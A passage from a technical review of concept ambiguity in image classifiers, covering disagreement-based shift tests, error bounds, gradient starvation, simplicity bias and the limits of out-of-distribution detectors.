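n ≥ 2·ln(2N/δ) / g².

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that any head's measured error rate is off by more than g/2. If every measurement is within that margin, the best head also has the lowest measured error rate. For two exact candidates, g equals the mix rate. With δ = 5%, the formula gives 36 labels at a mix rate of 50% and 877 at 10%, compared with 5 and 29 in the table. The formula's numbers are higher because it also covers heads that make mistakes. The number of heads matters much less than the gap. With a gap of 10%, going from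 2 heads to 20 raises the number of labels from 877 to 1,337.

Unlabelled data give only an upper limit on g. Two heads that disagree on 10% of the target cannot differ in error rate by more than 10 percentage points, but their error rates could be equal if each is wrong on half of the disputed inputs. In an experiment on images that each combine a digit with an object, Lee and colleagues needed one label to identify the better head when they chose the input by disagreement, and about 32 when they chose inputs at random.

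### Testing a whole batch for disagreement

Often nobody has listed the candidate concepts, and practitioners have to decide whether to keep trusting a model on a new batch of inputs. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) adapted Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron algorithm for this purpose. They call a shift harmful if several models that do well on the source are more likely to disagree on target inputs than on source inputs. Their definition is close to that of concept ambiguity, but it applies to whole distributions.

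Their test, the Detectron, works as follows:

1. Take the deployed model and an unlabelled batch of, say, 50 target inputs.
2. Train a rival model to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on the batch. Each batch input has a weight of 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 is worth less than getting one more source example right.
3. Remove the inputs on which the rival disagrees, and train another rival on the rest. Stop after at most five rivals, and record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
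4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with batches of 50 held-out source inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the target batch is higher than in 95% of the source batches.

The test needs a comparison with source batches because a flexible network can learn to disagree on almost anything. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the rivals for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both source and target batches. The test therefore checks whether rivals learn to disagree more easily on the target than on the source. To limit overfitting, the researchers also stop training a rival if its performance on other source data drops by more than 5%.

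A second version of the test averages the predicted probabilities of the deployed model and its rivals, then compares how uncertain these averages are on the two kinds of batch. Ginsberg and colleagues tried both versions on three shifts. The first was to CIFAR-10.1, a later re-collection of a standard set of small photographs, where the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second was to a new hospital in Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images, where accuracy fell from 93% to 81%. The third was between countries in a set of heart-disease records. The table gives the percentage of 100 target batches that each test flagged, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. "Plain ensemble" means disagreement among ordinarily trained models.

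| Shift | Batch size | Plain ensemble | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23 | 37 | 35 |
| | 20 | 40 | 54 | 56 |
| | 50 | 74 | 83 | 92 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10 | 97 | 97 |
| | 20 | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| | 50 | 13 | 96 | 100 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2 | 24 | 45 |
| | 20 | 0 | 57 | 88 |
| | 50 | 32 | 82 | 100 |

The Detectron's results on very small batches are impressive, but they do not show that it separates ambiguity from novelty. The tissue images from the new hospital have visibly higher contrast because it used different equipment, so they resemble the cow photographed through an unfamiliar camera. On the heart-disease records, a classifier trained only to tell source from target flagged 98% of the batches of 50, more than the disagreement version of the Detectron did. Ginsberg and colleagues also prove that a large enough excess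 of disagreement on fresh target inputs implies a shift, but not that the shift is harmful.

The result also depends on the class of models. In a toy problem where the true boundary is a quadratic curve, Ginsberg and colleagues compared a target set close to the source with one further away. Straight lines that fit the source did not disagree on either set. Quadratic curves disagreed only on the distant set, and more flexible curves disagreed on both. A model class too simple to contain the true rule can therefore miss a harmful shift.

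The Detectron needs the source data whenever it tests a new batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a disagreement-based monitor that needs no training data after deployment. Under certain assumptions, D3M is guaranteed to raise few false alarms when a shift is harmless and to detect harmful shifts reliably. The tradeoff is that its detection rate varies more from run to run.

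### Bounding the error with the worst plausible rival

An alarm does not tell us how inaccurate the model might be. Rosenfeld and Garg use a rival model to estimate an upper limit. For a trained model h and another classifier h′, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* as

Δ(h, h′) = (share of the target on which h and h′ differ) − (share of the source on which they differ).

If h′ is the correct rule, these shares are simply the error rates of h. The target error of h is therefore its source error plus Δ(h, correct rule). We don't know the correct rule on the target, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic" to make Δ as large as they can. They then assume that the correct rule would not make it larger. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

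target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_S·n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples used to measure the first two terms. With 10,000 of each and δ = 1%, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. If there are only 68 target examples, as in some of their tests, it is about 19 points.

In the quadrant example, if h is the x1 rule, the best critic is the x2 rule. The bound is then 50% plus the sampling term, much as with the HΔH-divergence. When h fits the source perfectly, the calculation is nearly the same as for Stavropoulos's shift multiaccuracy error.

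A large discrepancy does not prove ambiguity. Suppose again that all the target points lie in a narrow wedge in the middle of the lower-right quadrant. A line just beside the wedge can disagree with h on the whole target while disagreeing with it on half of the source. The discrepancy is then about 50%, although every fitting line predicts plus for all of the target points.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, using linear critics built on either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw scores it gives each class. For models trained without domain-adversarial methods, the bound held in every case with internal features and in 99% of cases with logits. Four existing methods gave error estimates at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. But their estimates were closer on average. The best was off by 6.7 percentage points, compared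 with 15 for the bound from logits and 28 for the bound from internal features.

The bound from logits held in only 75% of cases for domain-adversarial models, whose training removes features that distinguish source from target. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted problems with these models. A critic with discrepancy Δ can distinguish source from target inputs to some degree. Guessing "target" when the critic and the model disagree, and "source" otherwise, is correct with probability (1 + Δ)/2 if source and target are equally common. Training that makes source and target hard to tell apart therefore also makes a good critic hard to find, even if the model's errors remain.

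Concept ambiguity could cause a similar failure. If a network has learned to classify by the ground and its logits carry no information about the animal, no critic built on those logits can classify by the animal. The bound could then be far too low for cows on sand. None of the 11 benchmarks was designed to set two known concepts against each other, so the high success rates do not rule out this failure.

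Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, show that with more than two classes, the losses used to train the critics in both the Detectron (Ginsberg and colleagues) and Rosenfeld and Garg's method can fail to maximise the disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data. To maximise it, the critic should disagree with the original prediction on any input that is more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes and equal weight on source and target, the Detectron's loss makes the critic disagree only if the input is more than nine times as common in the target, because the loss spreads probability evenly over the nine other classes and the original prediction can remain the most probable. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the threshold is 1.8 times. If the critic disagrees too little, the error bound is too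 low.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability of the model's own prediction. Training with it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. It also improved the Detectron on heart-disease records with five severity levels, raising the AUROC for batches of 10 from 0.82 to 0.91. The AUROC here is the probability that a random shifted batch scores higher than a random unshifted one. Even with this loss, the error bounds failed more often than they should have at small values of δ. With two classes, as in the cow and camel example, the losses are equivalent and the problem does not arise.

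### When independently trained models agree

An easier way to estimate error is to train several models in the ordinary way and measure how often they agree on the target. By the reasoning behind the 2ε bound, two models that disagree on 20% of the target have an average error of at least 10%. But high agreement does not guarantee low error. Two networks that both classify by the ground will agree on every cow on sand and be wrong each time, so with a mix rate of 10%, they have 10% error despite agreeing on the whole target.

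Some methods estimate accuracy from agreement by assuming that the models are calibrated on the target, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that models calibrated on the source are usually no longer calibrated on unfamiliar data. Two networks that rely on the same shortcut can both be confident and wrong, and without labels we would not see that they were miscalibrated.

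In the Camelyon17 experiment, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points, but disagreement within the plain ensemble flagged only 13% of the batches of 50, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. Models trained to disagree flagged 96%. When Ginsberg and colleagues instead measured the uncertainty of the plain ensemble's averaged probabilities, they flagged 82% of the batches, so its predictions did contain some sign of the shift.

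Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that independent models can share a shortcut. They trained two networks separately on pictures in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land, then used target labels to pick the better one. Its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 36%, which is below chance and only about one point higher than the plain ensemble's. In a three-dimensional version of the quadrant problem, independently trained models relied about equally on all three inputs. In two dimensions, models that all settle near the diagonal line would agree almost everywhere, including on the quarter of the target that this line gets wrong.

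## Why standard training settles on one concept without warning

Standard training adjusts one model's weights to reduce its average loss on the source data. Once the model can use the ground to classify a photograph correctly and confidently, that photograph has almost no further effect on the weights. If this happens early for every photograph, the model may learn very little about the animal.

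### How one feature starves another

A classifier that separates cows from camels might use two features, x1 for the ground and x2 for the animal. Grass and cows count as +1, sand and camels as −1. The classifier computes a logit, c1·x1 + c2·x2, and converts it to a probability of "cow", 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). In the source data both features always match the label, so every photograph has a logit of size m = c1 + c2 with the correct sign. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). The gradient's size is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.0009 when m is 7.

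Suppose the ground is the stronger signal, so that each training step raises c1 six times as much as c2. (This happens if x1 enters the input at √6 times the scale of x2, because the scale multiplies both the gradient and the logit.) If both coefficients start at zero, c1 is 6 and c2 is 1 when m reaches 7. The gradient is then about 1/550 of its initial size, and training has nearly stopped. Without the ground, the same amount of training would have raised c2 to about 5.

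A camel on grass has x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Its logit is 6 − 1 = 5, so the model labels it a cow with 99.3% confidence. For a cow on grass, the logit is 7 and the confidence is 99.9%. The conflict between the two features lowers the model's confidence by just over half a percentage point. A classifier with coefficients of 3.5 and 3.5 would give the same probabilities on every source photograph but would assign 50% to the camel on grass.

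This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it by the strength of features instead. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. This happens in the worked example, where c2 reaches 1 when the ground is six times as strong, but would have reached about 2.9 with the same amount of training if the two features had been equally strong.

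Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs when two features differ in strength and learning one affects how the network learns the other. The proof covers two-class problems with weakly linked features, and very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights. Its "features" are directions computed from the network's gradients on the training data, and they need not match anything a person would name, such as "animal" or "ground".

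They also trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could just separate them. The network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this put the boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

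A second experiment trained models to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. The colour matched the label for 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but for only 10% of the test set. Standard training reached 91% accuracy on the training data and 24% on the test data. Starvation only partly explains this gap, because a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, which made colour a better predictor than shape during training. A more informative comparison is with *spectral decoupling*, a penalty on the square of the logits that limits how confident the model can become. It raised test accuracy to 68%.

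The penalised model had still learned the colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both models scored 9.4%. Only the standard model was completely confident in these predictions, so in the penalised model the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour. They tuned all the methods on the test environment and present the result as a probe of what the network learns. The penalty would not correct the prediction for the camel on grass in the worked example, because the two features coincide on every source photograph. c1 and c2 would keep their ratio of 6 to 1 and stop growing sooner.

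### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. It helps explain why large networks that could memorise random labels still do well on new data from the source distribution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strong this bias is when a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label.

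Shah and colleagues made 50,000 training images by joining pictures from two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each image in the first class had a 0 above a car, and each image in the second had a 1 above a truck. A network could therefore classify by the digit, the vehicle or both. They tested which it used by replacing one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image and leaving the label unchanged.

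They did this for four well-known image networks. Randomising the vehicles left the AUC (here the area under the precision-recall curve) at 1.00. Randomising the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. The networks had ignored the vehicles completely, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The result held for two other pairings of digits and objects.

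The logits also hardly changed when Shah and colleagues randomised the vehicles, so the model was about as confident on a 0 above a truck, the equivalent of a cow on sand, as on a 0 above a car. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) conclude more generally that a model with this bias can be confident on unfamiliar inputs even when the complex features contradict the simple one.

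Digits and vehicles differ in many ways, so Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four. Networks trained on data with one linear feature and 249 5-slab features used only the linear one. For a simplified version of these data, they prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the linear feature and barely changes its weights on the complex one.

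The networks still relied on the simple feature when it was less accurate. In one dataset, the linear feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of several 7-slab features could predict all of them. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data and between 98% and 99.9% on training data, so they had memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong. Without the linear feature, the same networks could learn the 7-slab features and reach 100%.

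### Which feature a network learns

Shah and colleagues compared two levels of difficulty at a time. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ranked several features at once. They trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images that combined values from different classes. If the training data pair small with class 1, triangles with class 2 and blue with class 3, the predicted class for a small blue triangle reveals which feature the network used.

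The researchers tried three types of network, and all of them relied mainly on colour. With three classes, a network that classifies only by colour should score 100% when the test labels follow colour and 33.3% when they follow any other feature. Two of the networks came close to this pattern. The third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed across ten random initialisations. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the label, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

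To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues measured how large a ResNet had to be to learn each feature with less than 1% training error.

| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the order of preference. They argue that this is because far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This is close to the prior described earlier, in which each extra bit of description halves a rule's weight. To check their explanation, they disturbed the weights of trained networks and trained them again. Networks that had classified by shape, size or orientation switched to colour more often as the disturbances grew, while those that had classified by colour returned to it even after large disturbances.

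This explanation is about how common each kind of solution is, while gradient starvation is about the path training takes. Both predict that the model will rely on colour here, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributes.

The results were less clear-cut on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single feature accounted for their predictions. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. Another possible reason is that the networks combined the three labelled features.

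Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that these experiments partly combine. *Predictivity* is how often a feature indicates the right label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. They generated data from two hidden features. The "core" feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more predictive but appeared in the input at a larger scale. Even the statistically optimal classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut, so they compared each network with that classifier and counted only the excess reliance as bias.

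When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut feature was scaled up enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear models were relatively unbiased. Hermann and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ReLU networks have this bias but two-layer linear networks do not.

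The linear classifier in the worked example was strongly biased towards the ground, which may seem to contradict this. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' features were each wrong about 10% of the time, often on different examples. Their source data therefore included conflicts between the features, which could correct a linear model that relied too heavily on the shortcut. When the spurious correlation is complete, there are no such conflicts, so even a linear model keeps whatever balance it first reached.

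They also tested availability in images. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, it favoured the circle even when the square predicted the label better. In photographs of animals, the background often fills more of the frame than the animal, which may be one reason networks learn backgrounds so readily.

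### Why different random seeds lead to the same concept

A random seed typically sets a network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The data, architecture and loss largely determine which feature is easiest to learn, and the seed changes none of them. In the worked example, starting c2 at 0.1 instead of zero would change its final value by less than 0.1, and the model would still classify a camel on grass as a cow with about 99% confidence.

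Shah and colleagues tried starting weights that differed far more than those from two random seeds. They took a network that already relied on 7-slab features, blended its weights with random ones, and continued training on data that also contained a linear feature. When the starting weights were half random or more, the network came to use the linear feature alone. Even with no random weights, it began to use the linear feature alongside the 7-slab features.

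In one of their datasets, the only linear feature was right 75% of the time, while the 7-slab features were always right. Each independently trained network scored about 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten networks, because their members made mistakes on the same inputs. When every feature was a 5-slab feature, networks trained from different seeds learned different features, and ensembling improved accuracy by roughly 15% with five networks and 20% with ten.

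An ordinary ensemble can therefore reveal ambiguity between concepts that are about equally easy to learn, but usually not between an easy concept and a hard one. Agreement among its models is very weak evidence that the data are unambiguous. Suppose the ground and the animal both fit the source data, and each training run has a 99% chance of learning the ground. Ten independent runs will all learn the ground about 90% of the time. If the data were unambiguous, the ten models would always agree, so seeing them agree raises the odds that the data are unambiguous by a factor of only about 1.1. Disagreement would be much more informative, but we would see it in only about one ensemble out of ten.

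Models can also agree for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. In Lee and colleagues' three-dimensional version of the quadrant problem, all three inputs are equally simple. The researchers used the correlation between each input and a model's predictions to plot the model in a triangle, where each corner represented reliance on a single input. Independently trained models clustered near the middle, relying about equally on all three inputs, while heads trained to disagree were much closer to the corners.

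The worked example explains the cluster. Three equally strong features that always match the label receive equal coefficients, so at m = 7 each coefficient would be 7/3. If two features then indicate plus and the third indicates minus, the logit is 7/3 and the model predicts plus with 91% confidence. Every seed gives nearly the same model, and none of these models shows that the third feature could have been the intended one.

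Shah and colleagues' 5-slab features were also equally simple, but networks trained from different seeds learned different ones. This is probably because a single straight boundary can combine several linear features, whereas no comparably simple boundary combines several sets of alternating bands. A network that has learned one set of bands gains little by learning another, and small differences in the initial weights can decide which it learns first. The members of an ordinary ensemble may therefore agree even when the features are equally simple.

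### What planted features leave open

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the competing features into the data themselves, which let them test each feature separately, for example by swapping the vehicles under the digits. Some natural datasets, such as chest X-rays in which a drain marks patients already under treatment, also contain two concepts that fit equally well, but neither the experiments nor such examples show how common this is.

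The planted features also differ greatly in difficulty. Orientation needed more than 200 times as many parameters as colour, and telling a car from a truck is much harder than telling a 0 from a 1. Rival concepts in practice may be closer in difficulty. A label of "tank" might mean any armoured vehicle or only those with a gun, and it isn't obvious which is easier for a network to learn. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that the bias shrinks as the difference in availability shrinks. The near-total reliance on one feature that Shah and colleagues observed is therefore probably an extreme case.

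Researchers also cannot yet list the concepts that fit the labels of an ordinary photograph collection and rank them by simplicity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. They give one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Its own definition compares two features, and for coloured digits it restricts both colour and digit to two values.

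*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can be harmful even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others. But a model can do worse on a harder group without having learned the wrong concept.

Simplicity bias can also help a model learn the intended concept, when that concept is the simpler one. If a labeller meant "grass" and "sand" all along, for example, the classifier that ignored the animals would be the right one. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that in such cases gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting, by keeping it from learning weaker features that happen to fit the training data. Shah and colleagues' account of failures under distribution shift rests on the hypothesis that the simple features tend to be the unintended ones.

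## Whether novelty detectors notice concept ambiguity

A classifier that relies on the ground to identify animals will confidently mislabel a cow on sand. The usual safeguard against unfamiliar inputs is a novelty detector, often called an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score is too low. A perfect detector would flag the cow on sand, but real detectors measure something easier to compute than novelty and may miss it.

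### Four common scores

Let f_c(x) be the logit for class c, and p_c(x) the probability that the model computes from the logits. Let φ(x) be the activations in the network's last hidden layer, known as its features. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of class c in the source data, and S the covariance of the features within classes. A low value counts as novel for each of these scores:

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
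|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c p_c(x) | Is the model sure which known class to choose? |
| Energy score | ln Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) | Are the logits large? |
| Mahalanobis score | −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) | Are the features close to those of some known class? |
| Density model | estimate of p(x) | How common were such inputs in the source data? |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that novelty detectors do not test whether an input came from a different distribution. They also do not test whether two concepts disagree.

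The first two scores contain a faint signal of ambiguity for the classifier that relied six times as much on the ground as on the animal. Its logit is 7 for a cow on grass and −5 for a cow on sand, which it misclassifies as a camel. The maximum softmax probability falls from 0.999 on grass to 0.993 on sand, and the energy score falls from 3.5 to 2.5 if the two classes have equal and opposite logits. If the logits of both kinds of photograph vary with a standard deviation of 2, the cow on sand gets the lower score about 76% of the time. But a camera with poor contrast that halves both features gives a cow on grass a logit of 3.5 and a probability of 0.971. Both scores are then lower for this picture than for the cow on sand, which marks it as more novel even though the animal rule and the ground rule agree on it.

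The Mahalanobis score can detect an unusual combination of features, but variation in other features may hide it. Suppose the features vary independently within each class, and cows and camels differ by 4 standard deviations in an animal feature and by 10 in a ground feature. A cow on sand is closest to the camels, and the animal feature adds 4² = 16 to its squared distance. With only these two features, the AUROC for telling cows on sand from source photographs would be 0.99. A ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last hidden layer. If the other 510 are uninformative, the squared distances of source photographs average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the extra 16 gives an AUROC of only about 0.64. A camera that shifts every feature by half a standard deviation adds 128 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99.

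A density model can flag the cow on sand only if it represents the animal and the ground jointly, since cows and sand are each common. Modelling the source data in more detail does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues imagine source data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would rate a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, which does not help someone looking for other animals.

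They also give an example with numbers on a line, where source inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the source density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because it ranks larger numbers as more novel. To find the best ranking, we would have to know what the novel inputs look like.

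### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis score to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

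To find out how often this happens in larger models, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three sets of images from outside those classes. For each combination of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate source features from novel features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. On the harder sets, the oracle still could not clearly separate the two. They treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but they present the oracle as a proxy for the best possible performance.

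This conclusion applies to concept ambiguity. If a network has learned to recognize only the ground, it computes the same features for a cow on sand and a camel on sand, and no score based on those features can distinguish them. Shah and colleagues' networks, which ignored the vehicle beneath each digit, were close to this extreme.

Li and colleagues also used the oracle to measure how much irrelevant features matter. They reduced the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC on known novel images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the 32 combinations that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on the other two. The cow on sand poses the same problem, since someone who knew to look at the animal feature would already have a candidate concept in mind.

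Scores based on the model's confidence did poorly too. Across 14 networks and three sets of novel images, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of source images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Li and colleagues also tested familiar ImageNet photographs that have more than one reasonable label because they contain objects from several classes. The scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This agrees with Weiss and colleagues' finding that label ambiguity and novelty need different detectors.

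### Ensembles, scale and an extra class

Li and colleagues also reject ensembles and Bayesian methods as a principled way of detecting novelty. These methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, and this uncertainty shrinks with more source data, whether or not unseen classes exist. When the researchers trained a Bayesian classifier on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made it worse at detecting novelty, until it did about as badly as a single ordinary model.

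This argument does not apply to concept ambiguity. The animal rule and the ground rule give the same label to every source photograph, so a million more source photographs would not change the rules' relative probabilities. An exact Bayesian learner with both rules in its prior would remain uncertain about the cow on sand. In practice, ensembles tend to lose this uncertainty because independently trained networks often learn the same easy feature.

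Detection improved slowly with model size. Even with the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on the hardest set was above 5%. On that set, the maximum softmax probability detector accepted 56% of the novel images with this network and 83% with a ResNet-18. Pretraining on more varied images should make it more likely that the features represent both the animal and the ground, but it would not show which one the labels referred to, and it does not remove the irrelevant features.

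They also examined a remedy that adds a class for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This result concerns only unseen classes. A cow on sand belongs to a known class, so a classifier that put it under "anything else" would be wrong under both rules.

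### How a familiar background hides novelty

Li and colleagues did not control how strongly an unintended feature predicted the label in their experiments. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) controlled this in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds, with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on the matching background. At 50%, the background does not predict the type of bird. They tested whether the energy score could detect empty landscapes and unrelated images, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of source images.

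As the match rose from 50% to 90%, the detector's miss rate rose from 20% to 57% on unrelated scene photographs from one test set and from 15% to 44% on pictures of house numbers. It also rose from 60% to 74% on empty landscapes, but with only four runs per setting and a standard deviation of about 12 points, this increase could be chance. The network labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as water birds, so it was clearly using the background.

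They also compared several scores on the birds and on a second task, where the network learned to recognise grey hair from photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. For this task, the novel images with a familiar unintended feature were photographs of bald men. The table gives the percentage of novel images that each score missed. The Gram score compares the correlations between a network's activations with the correlations seen in training.

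| Score | Empty landscapes | Unrelated images (bird task) | Bald men | Unrelated images (hair task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 75 | 48 | 84 | 23 |
| Energy | 74 | 37 | 71 | 14 |
| Mahalanobis | 69 | 1 | 79 | 2 |
| Gram | 58 | 1 | 81 | 3 |

The Mahalanobis and Gram scores caught nearly all the unrelated images but missed most of the images that shared the unintended feature. They may also miss concept ambiguity, because the cow on sand has a familiar background too. Testing a detector only on unrelated images could easily lead us to overestimate it.

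We cannot read the table as miss rates for ambiguous inputs, though. An empty lake should be rejected because it contains neither a water bird nor a land bird, but it lacks the conflicting evidence that an ambiguous input contains. In the cow and camel example, an empty meadow gets a logit of 6, all of it from the ground. The cow on sand gets −5, because the animal's contribution partly offsets the ground's. A score based on confidence would therefore rate the cow on sand as slightly more novel than the empty meadow.

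Ming and colleagues also prove that if a classifier uses the background at all, it can assign any level of confidence to an input with no relevant object, provided the input's background feature is strong enough. The proof assumes normally distributed features and a linear classifier. It shows that such inputs exist but not how often they occur in deployment.

### Disagreement without rival concepts

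Novelty detectors often miss ambiguity, and detectors based on disagreement can react to novelty. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) uses disagreement to find new classes, such as an unknown disease in a hospital's X-rays.

In one experiment, the source data contained the digits 0 to 4 from photographs of house numbers, and an unlabelled set contained all ten digits. The experiment used three copies of a classifier trained on the source data. Each copy was then fine-tuned on the source data plus the unlabelled set, with every unlabelled image given a single arbitrary label for that copy, for example 1 for the first copy and 3 for the second. A 2 from the unlabelled set that is labelled 3 conflicts with the correctly labelled 2s in the source data, so a network learns this wrong label late. A 7 causes no such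 conflict, so the network learns its label early. If training stops at the right time, the copies agree on the digits 0 to 4 and disagree on the digits 5 to 9. Without early stopping, they would also disagree on the familiar digits.

The score is the average distance between the copies' predicted probabilities. It detected the new digits with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with five classes in the source data and five new ones, the AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.80. Half of each unlabelled set came from the new classes, which favours the method, but Țifrea and colleagues report good performance over a broad range of proportions.

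No rival concept is involved here, because nobody who labelled the digits 0 to 4 would plausibly have meant "3, or anything from 5 to 9". But a network that follows this rule fits the source labels perfectly, so the 7 falls inside the disagreement region if the hypothesis class includes every network that fits those labels. Such a class is again too rich for disagreement to distinguish ambiguity from novelty. Țifrea and colleagues also report that their method flags mildly corrupted photographs of known classes, which correspond to the cow on grass seen through an unfamiliar camera.

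D-BAT, Pagliardini and colleagues' method for training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data, also improved novelty detection. They trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used images from the other five as the unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Ordinary ensembles often assigned these images to a class with probability above 0.9, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. In another experiment, two-model ensembles trained on the digits 0 and 1 were tested on artificial images made by blending the two digits or extrapolating beyond them. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, but D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain far from it. Because novel inputs can make D-BAT ensembles uncertain too, we need further evidence, such as a person's judgement of what the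 models disagree about, before we can attribute their disagreement to concept ambiguity.

### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, measure how much a prediction could change without training any further models. They look for directions in which one can move a trained network's weights while hardly changing its training loss. These are the directions in which the loss has little curvature, and they come from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the columns of U are these flat directions and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, the score is

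E(x) = ‖Uᵀ g(x)‖.

To a first approximation, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction at x when the weights move randomly along the flat directions.

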